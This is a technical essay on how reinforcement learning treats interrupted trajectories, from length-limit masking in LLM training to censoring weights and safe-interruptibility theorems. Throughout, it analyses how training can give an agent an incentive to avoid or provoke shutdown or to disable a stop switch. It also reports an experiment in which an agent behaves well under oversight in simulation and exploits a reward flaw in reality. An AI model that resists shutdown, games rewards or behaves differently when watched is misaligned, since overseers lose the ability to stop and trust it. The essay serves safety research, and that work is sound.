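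Evidence from runs without a paired comparison is weaker. The coding model DeepCoder used a mask throughout its training, and its average response grew from 8,000 to 17,500 tokens, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. But Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built the model, also raised the limit to 32K partway through, which gave it more room to write. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) tested an explicit length penalty instead of a mask. Without that penalty, response length exploded. Yet with plain GRPO, which rewarded only the final outcome, responses shrank almost to nothing. Whether responses grow or shrink evidently depends on what else the reward encourages.

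Rewarding unfinished work instead of only masking it can also encourage padding. *Cliff* (2026) describes a method that finds the first mistake in a wrong answer and can give positive credit to the reasoning before it. When the researchers raised that credit from zero to its highest setting, the average response grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and average accuracy on mathematics fell from 65.7% to 64.0%.

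### What masking did to accuracy

The main argument for masking is that it improves accuracy. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They argue that penalising a cut response gives the model a misleading signal about whether its reasoning was valid. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and masking cut responses raised this to 36%.

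They then brought a penalty for length back in a gentler form. Responses up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and those between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens lose an amount that rises steadily from 0 to 1:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \frac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of response $y$. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, for example, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Anything past 20,480 tokens gets the full penalty of −1. With this soft punishment, accuracy rose from 38% to 41%.

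The ablation, which measures what each technique contributes, adds them one after another. The three-point gain was therefore measured with the mask and one other change already in place, and it might differ in another order. Yu and colleagues don't give the share of responses that hit the limit, so their results concern only accuracy. One clear advantage of the gradual penalty over a sudden one is that the model gets a signal before it reaches the limit.

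In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the mask while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with length limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At 8K, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses, masking clearly improved accuracy. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had almost disappeared at 24K. At 32K, the model did better with the penalty than with the mask.

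With the penalty in that last stage, the model scored 71.4% on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2024, compared with 70.2% with masking. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of such an average at 0.7 points, so the 1.2-point gap could be due to chance. The gap was wider on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, where the penalised model scored 48.0% and the masked one 45.1%. The researchers attribute the penalised model's better results to more concise responses, which fit within the limit more often.

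These scores conflict with the model card *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, which credits the mask with enabling DeepCoder to use 64K tokens after training with at most 32K. DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench did rise from 58% at 32K to 60.6% at 64K. The Decoder notes that the model it started from shows no similar gain, but all of DeepCoder's training separates the two models, not just the mask. Liu, Yang and colleagues compared otherwise matching runs, and their penalised model still led with 64K tokens, by 73.0% to 72.4% on AIME 2024 and by 48.7% to 45.7% on LiveCodeBench v6. So a penalty in the final stage did not stop the model from using extra space, though both versions had trained with the mask in the earlier stages.

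Li and colleagues report the best results for partial masking. When they masked every cut response, accuracy rose quickly, peaked and then fell. Masking fewer responses delayed the peak but made it higher. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with their complete method and a 4K-token limit scored 37.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 35.9% for a version of DAPO. With 8K tokens at test time, the scores were 38.7% and 36.3%. The method also includes a different way of choosing the sampling temperature, which sets how random the responses are, so we can't attribute the whole difference to masking.

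### Why the results differ

| Study | Limit in training | Share cut off at the start | Accuracy with a mask | Running into the limit with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 16K, plus 4K with a soft penalty | Not given | Higher | Not given |
| He and colleagues | 8K | About 40% in the main run | Unchanged when tested at 32K | More often |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 8K to 32K | About 30% at 8K | Higher at 8K, lower at 32K | Less concise responses at 32K |
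| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 8K to 20K | Not given | Higher at 8K, little change at 20K | Longer responses at 20K, shorter at 8K |
| Li and colleagues | 4K to 16K | Not given | Higher with a partial mask | Lengths closer to the limit |

The length limit explains some of the disagreement. The AceReason experiments (Liu, Yang and colleagues) and the *Tricks or Traps* experiments (Liu, Liu and colleagues) both varied the limit, and in both, masking helped accuracy most when the limit was short. In the AceReason experiments, a longer limit also meant a later stage of training and harder problems, so they can't separate the effects of these factors. The *Tricks or Traps* experiments started from the same models under each limit, which makes it more likely that the limit itself matters.

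Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the share of responses cut off. When the limit cuts off 30% of them, many penalties fall on sound reasoning, so masking removes a lot of noise. A longer limit leaves less noise to remove. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies varied the share while holding the limit fixed. It also doesn't explain why He and colleagues saw no benefit at 8K, where the limit cut off an even larger share in their main run. Both teams tested accuracy on AIME with a 32K-token limit, but they used different starting models and training data, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

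The content of the cut responses probably matters as much as their number. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that a 20K limit mostly stops responses that are repeating themselves or can't end, while an 8K limit also stops much useful reasoning. A short limit therefore resembles the rain version of the warehouse example, and a long one is closer to the fault version. Under a long limit, penalising cut responses does little harm to accuracy, and masking them discards useful negative examples.

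The starting model may explain some of the differences in length. Under the same GRPO training, Li and colleagues saw responses from Qwen 3 models grow longer, while those from Qwen 2.5 models stayed the same length or shrank. The model that He and colleagues used descends from Qwen 2.5, which may partly explain why its responses shortened under the penalty. It still reached the length limit more often once the mask excluded cut-off responses from the baseline. No one has run the same set of masks on both model families.

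He et al. suggest another reason why masking failed to improve accuracy at 32K. As more responses hit the limit, the mask removes more of them, and the model learns from a smaller batch. They did not test this by adding responses to keep the batch at its original size.

### From length limits to shutdowns

Leaving a zero reward on every interrupted trajectory is likely to train a model to avoid interruption. In the length experiments, models began avoiding the cutoff early in training, sometimes by a much wider margin than necessary. A model that can influence how often people stop it could likewise learn to avoid being stopped.

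Masking removes that penalty but doesn't keep the rate of stops constant. In He and colleagues' experiment, the model reached the limit more often, though the size of the increase depended on the choice of baseline. This supports the earlier calculation that masking is not neutral, but it doesn't show that a model will seek stops, which would be more dangerous than drifting into them.

Accuracy is a poor check on whether masking has changed how often a model is cut off. The three treatments that He and colleagues compared gave the same accuracy with a 32K-token limit, although the share of cut responses had risen under one and fallen under another. A team that masks shutdowns and sees no change in its benchmarks could still have changed how often people need to stop the model. It would need to measure that separately, on comparable tasks and under the same supervision.

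The recommendation to keep the penalty does not apply to shutdown. He et al. wanted shorter responses, so it was useful for the model to learn to avoid the limit. An operator who wants to be able to stop a model at any time does not want it to learn to avoid being stopped. The accuracy gain from penalising long responses at 32K does not justify penalising shutdowns either, even if most of the runs that people stop are bad, because the team can label and penalise the bad work separately.

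These experiments also don't show how fast a model would learn to provoke or prevent a shutdown, which takes more than writing extra tokens. They used models of at most 32 billion parameters and groups of fresh attempts at the same problem, which deployment logs rarely contain.

Among real shutdowns, server restarts are the most similar to length-limit cutoffs, because they too are unrelated to the quality of the work and mostly affect long runs. However, a restart at a random time is harder to anticipate than a token limit, so a model has less opportunity to time its work around it. Stops by dissatisfied users are the least similar, because they depend on the user's judgement of the work, and none of these experiments tested how a model learns from such stops.

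## Reweighting the trajectories that ran to the end

Deleting or masking interrupted trajectories leaves too few records of the kinds of work that people often stop. Medical statisticians have a similar problem, which they call censoring, when patients drop out of a study early. One remedy is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. *Informative Censoring*, a study of COVID-19 deaths in hospitals, gives the example of 100 patients, 80 of whom go home before day 30. With this weighting, each of the 20 still in hospital counts as five patients, which brings the group back to 100.

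A training team can treat its logs in the same way by giving each completed trajectory a weight of one divided by its chance of not being stopped. The completed trajectory then stands in for similar ones that somebody interrupted. With the right weights, disabling the switch has zero value in both versions of the warehouse example. With masking, no single baseline could achieve this in both.

### Why the weighted average is right

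Let $p_t$ be the stop probability at step $t$, given everything that had happened up to then. A trajectory that completes all $T$ steps gets the weight

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{1-p_t}$$

and the estimated average return over $n$ logged trajectories is

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,W_i\,G_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if trajectory $i$ is complete and 0 if somebody stopped it. Suppose a run would earn $G$ if nobody could stop it. With stops, it reaches its end with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T)$, which is $1/W$. It therefore contributes $WG$ with probability $1/W$ and nothing otherwise, which averages to $G$. Because this holds for every run, $\hat J$ is on average the return the model would earn without shutdowns.

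If each step carries a 1% risk of a restart, for example, a completed ten-step run gets a weight of 1.1 and a completed hundred-step run gets a weight of 2.7. If half the tasks were originally long, deleting the interrupted runs reduces their share of the log to 29%, and the weights restore it to half.

In a policy gradient, the weight multiplies the whole term $(G_i-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The baseline then doesn't change the average update, as in ordinary training, because the weighted runs represent everything the model did. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring*, derive an update of this form for decisions meant to prolong something, such as the time a customer stays. They also calculate the error from ignoring censoring. If an outcome would occur with probability $S$ and remains observable with probability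 $G$, the uncorrected estimate is off by $S(G-1)$. For outside trips in the rain log, that is 1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.5, the same loss that gave the robot an incentive to disable the switch.

If the model has changed since it produced the log, the update also needs a factor that corrects for how differently the two versions act. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) keeps the two factors separate because one corrects for the actions taken and the other for the stops.

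### The two warehouse logs

In the rain version, the operator stops half the outside trips, so each of the 250 completed ones gets a weight of 2. The average is 250 × 2 × 1 / 500 = 1, which is correct.

In the fault version, the weights depend on the sensor reading. The operator never stops a sound trip, so each of the 250 sound trips has a weight of 1. Only 25 of the 250 faulty trips run to the end, so each of those has a weight of 10. The average is (250 × 1 × 1 + 25 × 10 × 0) / 500 = 0.5, which is also correct.

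If the robot disabled the switch, every weight would be 1 and the averages would still be 1 and 0.5, so the value of disabling the switch is 0 in both versions. Changing the stop probability on individual trips also has a value of 0. A faulty robot that raised its stop probability from 90% to 95% would complete half as many faulty trips, but each one would count 20 times instead of 10.

The cost is precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give the same precision, and the usual estimate, which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) sets out, is

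$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The rain version has an effective sample size of 500² / (250 × 2²) = 250, out of 500 outside trips. This is no worse than deletion, because the completed trips all have the same weight. The fault version has an effective sample size of 500² / (250 × 1² + 25 × 10²), or about 91. Most of the loss comes from weighting 25 trips to represent 250.

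This formula ignores the returns, so it can be substantially wrong. In the fault log, $\hat J$ is as precise as an average over 500 uninterrupted trips, because the heavy weights fall on trips that earned 0. If the team subtracts 1 from every reward, the faulty trips earn −1 and $\hat J$ is only as precise as an average over 26 trips. With a baseline close to the average return, as in most policy-gradient training, the formula's figure of 91 is about right.

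### How the conditions fail in deployment

The method needs some completed trajectories of every kind, but there are none for a behaviour that operators always stop. In *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024) warn of strong selection bias in clinical trials when a fixed rule determines who leaves the assigned treatment. AI agents often run under fixed rules too. For example, a monitor may halt every attempt to delete a production database.

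If the warehouse operator starts stopping every faulty trip, no completed faulty trip is left to reweight, so faulty trips disappear from the update. According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), the resulting error in an estimated return equals the expected reward of the behaviour missing from the log. Here that reward is 0, so $\hat J$ happens to stay correct, but the incentive becomes wrong. With a baseline of 0.55, a faulty trip with a 90% stop probability contributes −0.55 on average, while one that is certain to be stopped contributes 0. A faulty robot therefore gains 0.55 by doing something that the operator always stops.

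*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proposes three remedies for logs with gaps like this: forbid the missing actions, predict their rewards, or restrict the new policy. The first is often best when shutdown causes the gap, because a behaviour that people stop every time is usually one the team doesn't want. The team can block that behaviour or penalise it using a label for the behaviour itself.

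That reasoning fails for the rain robot, which did nothing wrong. Its operator also follows a fixed rule, stopping every outside trip in the rain. If the team includes the weather when it estimates the stop probability, dry trips get a weight of 1, no completed trips stand in for the rainy ones, and the average falls back to 0.5. If the team uses only the choice of job, dry trips get a weight of 2 and the average is 1. This works because rain doesn't affect what a trip would have earned. The stop model should therefore include whatever affects both the stop and the outcome. It can leave out what affects only the stop, since including it can make the estimate worse.

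The stop probability must also be accurate. Xuan and colleagues estimate it with a logistic regression on every visit at which a patient was still in the comparison. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* fits a separate model for each treatment group, which suggests fitting one for each kind of task. Small errors multiply over long runs. If the true stop probability is 1% per step and the team estimates 2%, a completed hundred-step run gets a weight of 7.5 instead of 2.7.

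Finally, the returns must be missing at random, so nothing unrecorded may influence both the stop and the outcome. Without the sensor reading, all 275 completed outside trips in the fault log get the same weight of 1.82, and the value of disabling the switch is −0.41, the same as with deletion. In simulated trials, Xuan and colleagues found that weighting with an imperfect set of variables still worked better in most scenarios than leaving the gaps uncorrected. The exception was a case where two biases had cancelled out, so correcting one made the estimate worse.

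### When the model changes its own stop probability

The weights remove the incentive only if they take account of what the model does to the stop probability. If the true probability for a run is $p$ but the team uses $\hat p$, the run's average contribution is

$$\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\,(G-b)$$

A model that lowers $p$ without changing $\hat p$ makes the run count for more. As with masking, training favors doing this in runs on course for more reward than the baseline, and favors raising $p$ in the rest.

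Suppose the robot disables the switch but the team keeps its old weights. Completed outside trips in the rain version still get a weight of 2, and completed faulty trips in the fault version still get a weight of 10.

| Calculation | Value of disabling, rain | Value of disabling, fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0 | 0 |
| Old weights, plain average $\hat J$ | +1 | 0 |
| Old weights, policy gradient with a fixed baseline (0.8 and 0.55) | +0.2 | −2.5 |
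| Old weights, average divided by the total weight | 0 | −0.41 |

In the first row of old weights, the rain robot appears to earn 2 per outside trip, so its incentive to disable the switch is twice as large as in the untreated log. In the fault version, each failure counts ten times in the gradient once the operator no longer stops any, which gives the robot a strong incentive to seek shutdown.

The stop model has to include whether the robot jammed the switch, because refitting the model on each new log isn't enough. If the rain robot jams the switch on half its outside trips, the overall stop rate falls to 25% and every completed outside trip gets a weight of 1.33. The trips with a jammed switch then appear to earn 1.33 on average and the others 0.67, so the update favours jamming. For a coding agent, the stop model might have to include the tone of the agent's progress reports, if reassuring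 reports make users less likely to intervene.

As a partial check, the team can average the weights, counting interrupted trajectories as 0. The result should be 1. In the rain log, the average for outside trips is 2 if the switch is fully disabled and the team keeps the old weights. But if the robot jams the switch half the time and the team refits the weights, the average is 1 even though the weights are wrong. The team can detect this error only by averaging jammed and ordinary trips separately.

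### When more data does not help

Even correct weights can fail if the chance of escaping a stop shrinks over time. Armstrong studied an agent that uses reweighted episodes to estimate the value of its original policy when an outside rule sometimes overrides its actions. In the counterexample, the original policy chooses rewards of −1 and −3 equally often, so its true value is −2. The override always picks −3, and in episode $n$ the agent escapes it with probability $1/(n\log n)$.

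These probabilities shrink slowly enough that the agent receives −1 infinitely often. But each such episode has a weight of $n\log n$, which is more than the total weight of all $n$ episodes so far if each had a weight of 1. Suppose the first one comes at episode 1,000, with a weight of about 6,900. The plain average jumps from about −1.5 to −8.4, while the average that divides by total weight jumps from −3 to about −1.1. Later episodes move the estimates back until another rare one occurs, and neither estimate ever converges to −2.

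Both methods converge if the probability of an override stays below some fixed limit less than 1. They also converge if that probability approaches 1, provided the chance of avoiding an override in episode $n$ falls no faster than $1/\log n$. At that rate, the chance is still 7% at the millionth episode, compared with less than one in ten million in the counterexample. Both methods also converge if the override keeps choosing every action of the original policy with at least some fixed probability. These results assume a finite environment and a fixed policy to evaluate, so they don't prove that a model will learn well while the team keeps retraining it.

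These conditions could fail if an operator gets steadily better at catching faults or if the operator's stops depend on each other. In Armstrong's two-state example, every episode contains an override in exactly one state. Each state goes without an override half the time, but the agent never sees an episode with no overrides, so it learns the wrong values. A supervisor who lets one mistake pass but always stops the next would leave a similar gap in the data. Convergence can also be very slow because the weighted returns can have infinite variance in an environment with loops.

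### Reducing the variance

If each step carries a 1% risk of interruption, a completed run of 1,000 steps gets a weight of about 23,000, so a single such run can dominate an update. When rewards arrive during the task, the team can instead divide each reward by the chance of reaching that step, which also lets interrupted runs contribute the rewards they received before stopping. This doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end.

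Clipping limits every weight to a maximum $U$, so a trajectory with weight $w > U$ counts for only $U/w$ of what it should. *Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) shows that when rewards are non-negative, clipping never biases the estimate upward. If the team clips at 1.5 in the rain version, outside trips average 0.75 and disabling the switch is worth +0.25. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), which covers related methods, describes how clipping can move a learned value to a point between those of the new and old policies. Here the learned value is halfway between the values with and without shutdowns.

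Lichtenberg and colleagues also raise the smallest weights to offset the bias, which reduced the overall error in their simulation. This is less useful for shutdown, because the runs most likely to end in a stop would still get too little weight, even if the overall average were correct.

Self-normalising divides the weighted sum of returns by the total weight instead of the number of trajectories. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* recommends it because a learner can otherwise improve its score by changing the total weight. The learner can do this by copying the logged actions, good or bad, when all losses are negative, or by avoiding them when all losses are positive. A self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of observed returns, and where the team sets zero doesn't affect how it ranks policies. It is biased in small samples, but *Rethinking the Effective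 Sample Size* (2018) notes that the bias typically shrinks in proportion to the number of samples.

That guarantee requires weights that average 1. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a setting where they don't, and where a policy can raise its self-normalised score by shrinking the total weight. A faulty robot that gets itself stopped more often than its weights account for would also score higher. Combining self-normalisation with a limit on the weights can also reverse the direction of the error. With a limit of 5 in the fault version, the self-normalised average rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which is enough to send the robot outside, while the effective sample size improves from 91 to 161.

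Trial statisticians also use stabilised weights, which multiply each weight by the overall chance of remaining in the patient's treatment group. This is harmless when they analyse each group separately. In the rain version, stabilising would reduce the weight of outside trips from 2 to 1, which is the same as ordinary masking.

A doubly robust estimate adds a prediction of the return. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to sequences of decisions. For a run with one point at which the operator might stop it, their formula becomes

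$$\hat G_i = \hat q_i + C_i W_i\,(G_i-\hat q_i)$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the return predicted from the record up to that point. An interrupted trajectory counts as its prediction, and completed ones correct the predictions where they were wrong. The average is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. In the fault version, suppose the team wrongly predicts 0.91 for every outside trip. With the correct weight of 10 on faulty trips, the estimate is still 0.5. If the weight is also wrong, say 5, the estimate is 0.73. The predictions have to come from separate data, for example the other half of the log.

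Good predictions also reduce variance, because the weights then multiply only small errors. The name "doubly robust" can mislead, because the version that Kubota and colleagues propose tolerates an error in either the old policy's action probabilities or the predicted outcome, but still needs the correct probability of censoring. Good predictions therefore can't correct for a bad stop model.

### Weights that serve another purpose

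Robotics researchers also reweight data around human interventions, usually to improve performance. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when it struggles. Sirius sorts the recorded steps into human demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions and the 15 robot actions before each intervention. It then trains the robot by imitation, weighting each step in class $c$ by $P^*(c)/P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share the designers want.

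The system weights human interventions so that they make up half the training data, and gives the steps before an intervention a weight of zero. If interventions are 5% of the log, each one counts ten times as much as it would unweighted. Success rates were 8% higher than with the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots, although each task had only one human operator. The need for human control also fell from round to round, which was one of the system's two stated goals.

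Both methods divide a desired share by an actual one, but censoring weights are meant to recover the mix of runs that would exist without stops, while Sirius is meant to produce a mix that makes stops rarer. On the rain log, Sirius would give zero weight to the decisions to go outside that preceded a shutdown, so the robot would choose indoors more often, as it does when it imitates only completed trips.

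### Sparing some runs at random

If operators always stop a behaviour, the team can get the missing data only by letting some of those runs continue. The payment company Stripe did this with its fraud filter. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes letting through a random 5% of the payments that the filter would have blocked and giving each a weight of 20 in later training. In his illustration, 4,000 of the 5,000 payments let through turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000 payments the filter would have blocked. The company doesn't have to estimate the probability that a payment is let through, because it sets that probability itself.

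If a warehouse operator who would otherwise stop every faulty trip spares a share $s$ of them, the effective sample size for the 500 outside trips is $1000s/(1+s)$. Sparing half gives 333, a tenth gives 91, and a hundredth gives only 10. Greater precision therefore requires allowing more faulty trips that the operator could have prevented.

Stripe limited that cost by letting through a smaller share of the payments that looked riskier, down to perhaps one in 10,000. A single payment could then have a weight of 10,000, and the company's performance figures jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day window. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) considers the opposite policy of letting through more of the cases that a system is least likely to approve, because it has the least data on them. In one of the paper's settings, letting cases through at a uniform rate would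 take 100 rounds on average to produce one example from the missing group. With shutdowns, however, the runs that people stop most reliably are often the most dangerous, so letting more of them continue would do the most harm even though it would yield the most useful data.

A team also shouldn't make a person's stop button fail at random, because people need to rely on it in an emergency. It is safer to randomly skip low-stakes automatic stops, such as a rule that halts an agent when it seems stuck. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, do something similar with a robot arm that normally gets automated help. Their system regularly reserves a period in which the robot works unassisted, extends it after repeated successes and shortens it after unsafe behaviour, though a person can still take over at any time. They didn't measure the separate effect of these periods.

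If the team keeps the human override, some spared runs will still end early, probably the worst ones. The team then needs weights for those stops too, and if people always step in at the same point, the data beyond it will still be missing. Completed examples of those runs can then come only from a simulator or a sandbox where letting the model continue can't hurt anyone.

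## Off-policy learning rules that ignore interruptions

Reweighting needs an accurate stop probability for every run, and a few heavily weighted trajectories can dominate the result. Some learning rules avoid both problems by valuing an action at its immediate reward plus an estimate of the reward the model could get from the next state onward if nobody intervened. A later shutdown therefore doesn't lower the action's value. Existing proofs that such rules are neutral towards shutdown cover only agents that keep a table of values for a small world. Most language models learn by policy gradient.

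### Interruption as an imposed policy

In the untreated warehouse log, shutdown appears as a consequence of the robot going outside, so training treats it as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong instead describe shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the robot follows an interruption policy, such as stopping all movement, instead of its learned policy. The log then records the stop as one of the robot's actions, and each action has the same effects as before.

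If $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, the robot's actual behaviour is

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits how often interruptions take effect at time $t$. Both belong to the agent's design. They describe what the agent does once somebody has pressed the button, not how likely a person is to press it.

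A coding agent could work the same way. The system would issue a "halt" action on the model's behalf instead of killing the process, and the log would record an action that the system executed but the model did not propose.

### Three update rules

Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move that estimate part of the way towards a target:

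$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}), \quad a_{\text{next}} \text{ is the action executed in } s'$$

$$\text{Safe Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'), \quad a' \text{ drawn from } \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Interruptions affect Sarsa's target through $a_{\text{next}}$, because after an operator takes over, the executed action is the operator's choice. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Safe Sarsa, which Orseau and Armstrong devised, draws a next action from the learned policy and uses it only to calculate the target.

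Suppose the warehouse log splits each outside trip into two steps. The robot first goes out, for no reward, and then either carries a box, for a reward of 1, or executes a stop that the operator imposes, for a reward of 0. On the rain log, Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values going outside at 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is carrying a box rather than stopping. Safe Sarsa reaches the same value once its policy has learned to carry boxes. Under both Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, disabling the stop switch would add 0 to the value of going outside.

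In the fault version, suppose the recorded state includes the sensor reading. Q-learning then learns from the 25 completed faulty trips that carrying on is worth 0 for a faulty robot, and from the other completed trips that it is worth 1 for one without a fault. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 with or without the switch. Q-learning learns the correct value in both versions, and the team doesn't have to discard any interrupted trips.

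### What the theorems require

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold for any interruption rule and any policy the operator imposes. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet this definition in a world with bounded rewards and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The proof also requires that the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that the agent keep trying every action in every state while its own policy gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimated value.

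An operator who always interrupts in some state would prevent that exploration, because the agent would never find out where its other actions lead. The stop probability therefore has to stay below 1, though it may approach 1 in the limit. One schedule that works sets both the exploration rate and the chance of escaping an interruption to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, so random choices that nobody interrupts become rarer but never stop. On the 10,000th visit, for example, both rates are 1%, and the chance of such a choice is 1 in 10,000.

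Sarsa fails the test, and a world with two states shows why. In state 1, the agent can take action $b$, which earns 0.9 and leaves it there, or action $a$, which earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action $a$ earns 1 again, but the operator interrupts with probability $\theta$ and forces action $b$, which earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing $a$ is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, it is worth less than

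$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75$$

The last term is a generous estimate that uses a reward of 1 for every later step. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximizes reward under interruptions therefore stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, and Sarsa learns to do the same. Q-learning keeps heading for state 2 and loses more than 0.05 in discounted reward.

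Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate. This agent cannot be built, and its shortfall from the best policy goes to zero only when averaged over time. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt extended the idea beyond interruptions. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, specifies states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their modified-action version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can also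 represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in another situation.

Several common training objectives yield the same policy in an ordinary decision process but different policies here. Reward maximisation yields the policy that collects the most reward after every modification is taken into account, so it allows both the adversarial state incentive and the adversarial policy incentive.

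Bellman optimality is the objective behind Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This equation does not contain $P_A$, so its solution is the best policy for a world without modifications. The virtual policy value replaces the maximum with an action drawn from the learned policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and leads to the same solution. Langlois and Everitt call the corresponding algorithm Virtual Sarsa.

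The empirical policy value uses the executed action, as does ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa. A policy with this objective accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores modification of its current action. It may avoid places where interruptions happen, but it has no incentive to disguise itself from a supervisor. The equations for this objective sometimes have no solution. Langlois and Everitt prove that the table-based versions of all three algorithms converge if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. For Empirical Sarsa, the proof also requires that a solution exists.

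### Four algorithms on three tasks

They tested these three algorithms and an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that score well. In their simulation-oversight task, the agent first chooses whether to do a job in reality or in a simulation, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the job honestly earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent gets −3.

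The rewards in the table follow from these rules and leave out random exploration. The last two columns cover the off-switch grid and a task in which drinking whisky makes the agent stumble.

| Algorithm | Choice of job | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
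| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

On the oversight task, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation, which allowed it to exploit the flaw in the reward in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable, although they receive less reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

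Ignoring interruptions has a drawback in deployment. The supervisor aborted these agents' real jobs every time, and they kept trying. A model that ignores stops will also keep doing whatever causes them, for as long as the reward favours it. Since the stops will not discourage bad conduct, the team has to penalise it under a separate label.

For the other two tasks, the paper reports 15 runs per algorithm in its graphs but 10 in its appendix. According to the appendix, every run ended with the same behaviour. During training, however, runs of Virtual Sarsa on the off-switch task switched between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They used a fixed rate because, with the usual shrinking one, the low value of being permanently interrupted spread back to earlier states extremely slowly.

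### Why off-policy learning is not the explanation

Leike and colleagues suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and that on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, do not. The results in the table don't fit this division. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it evaluates its current policy, but it behaves like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are also on-policy, but they differ from Virtual Sarsa and, on the oversight task, from each other. An algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its training target includes the executed next action or the total observed reward. A team can't conclude that its pipeline is neutral just because it trains off-policy.

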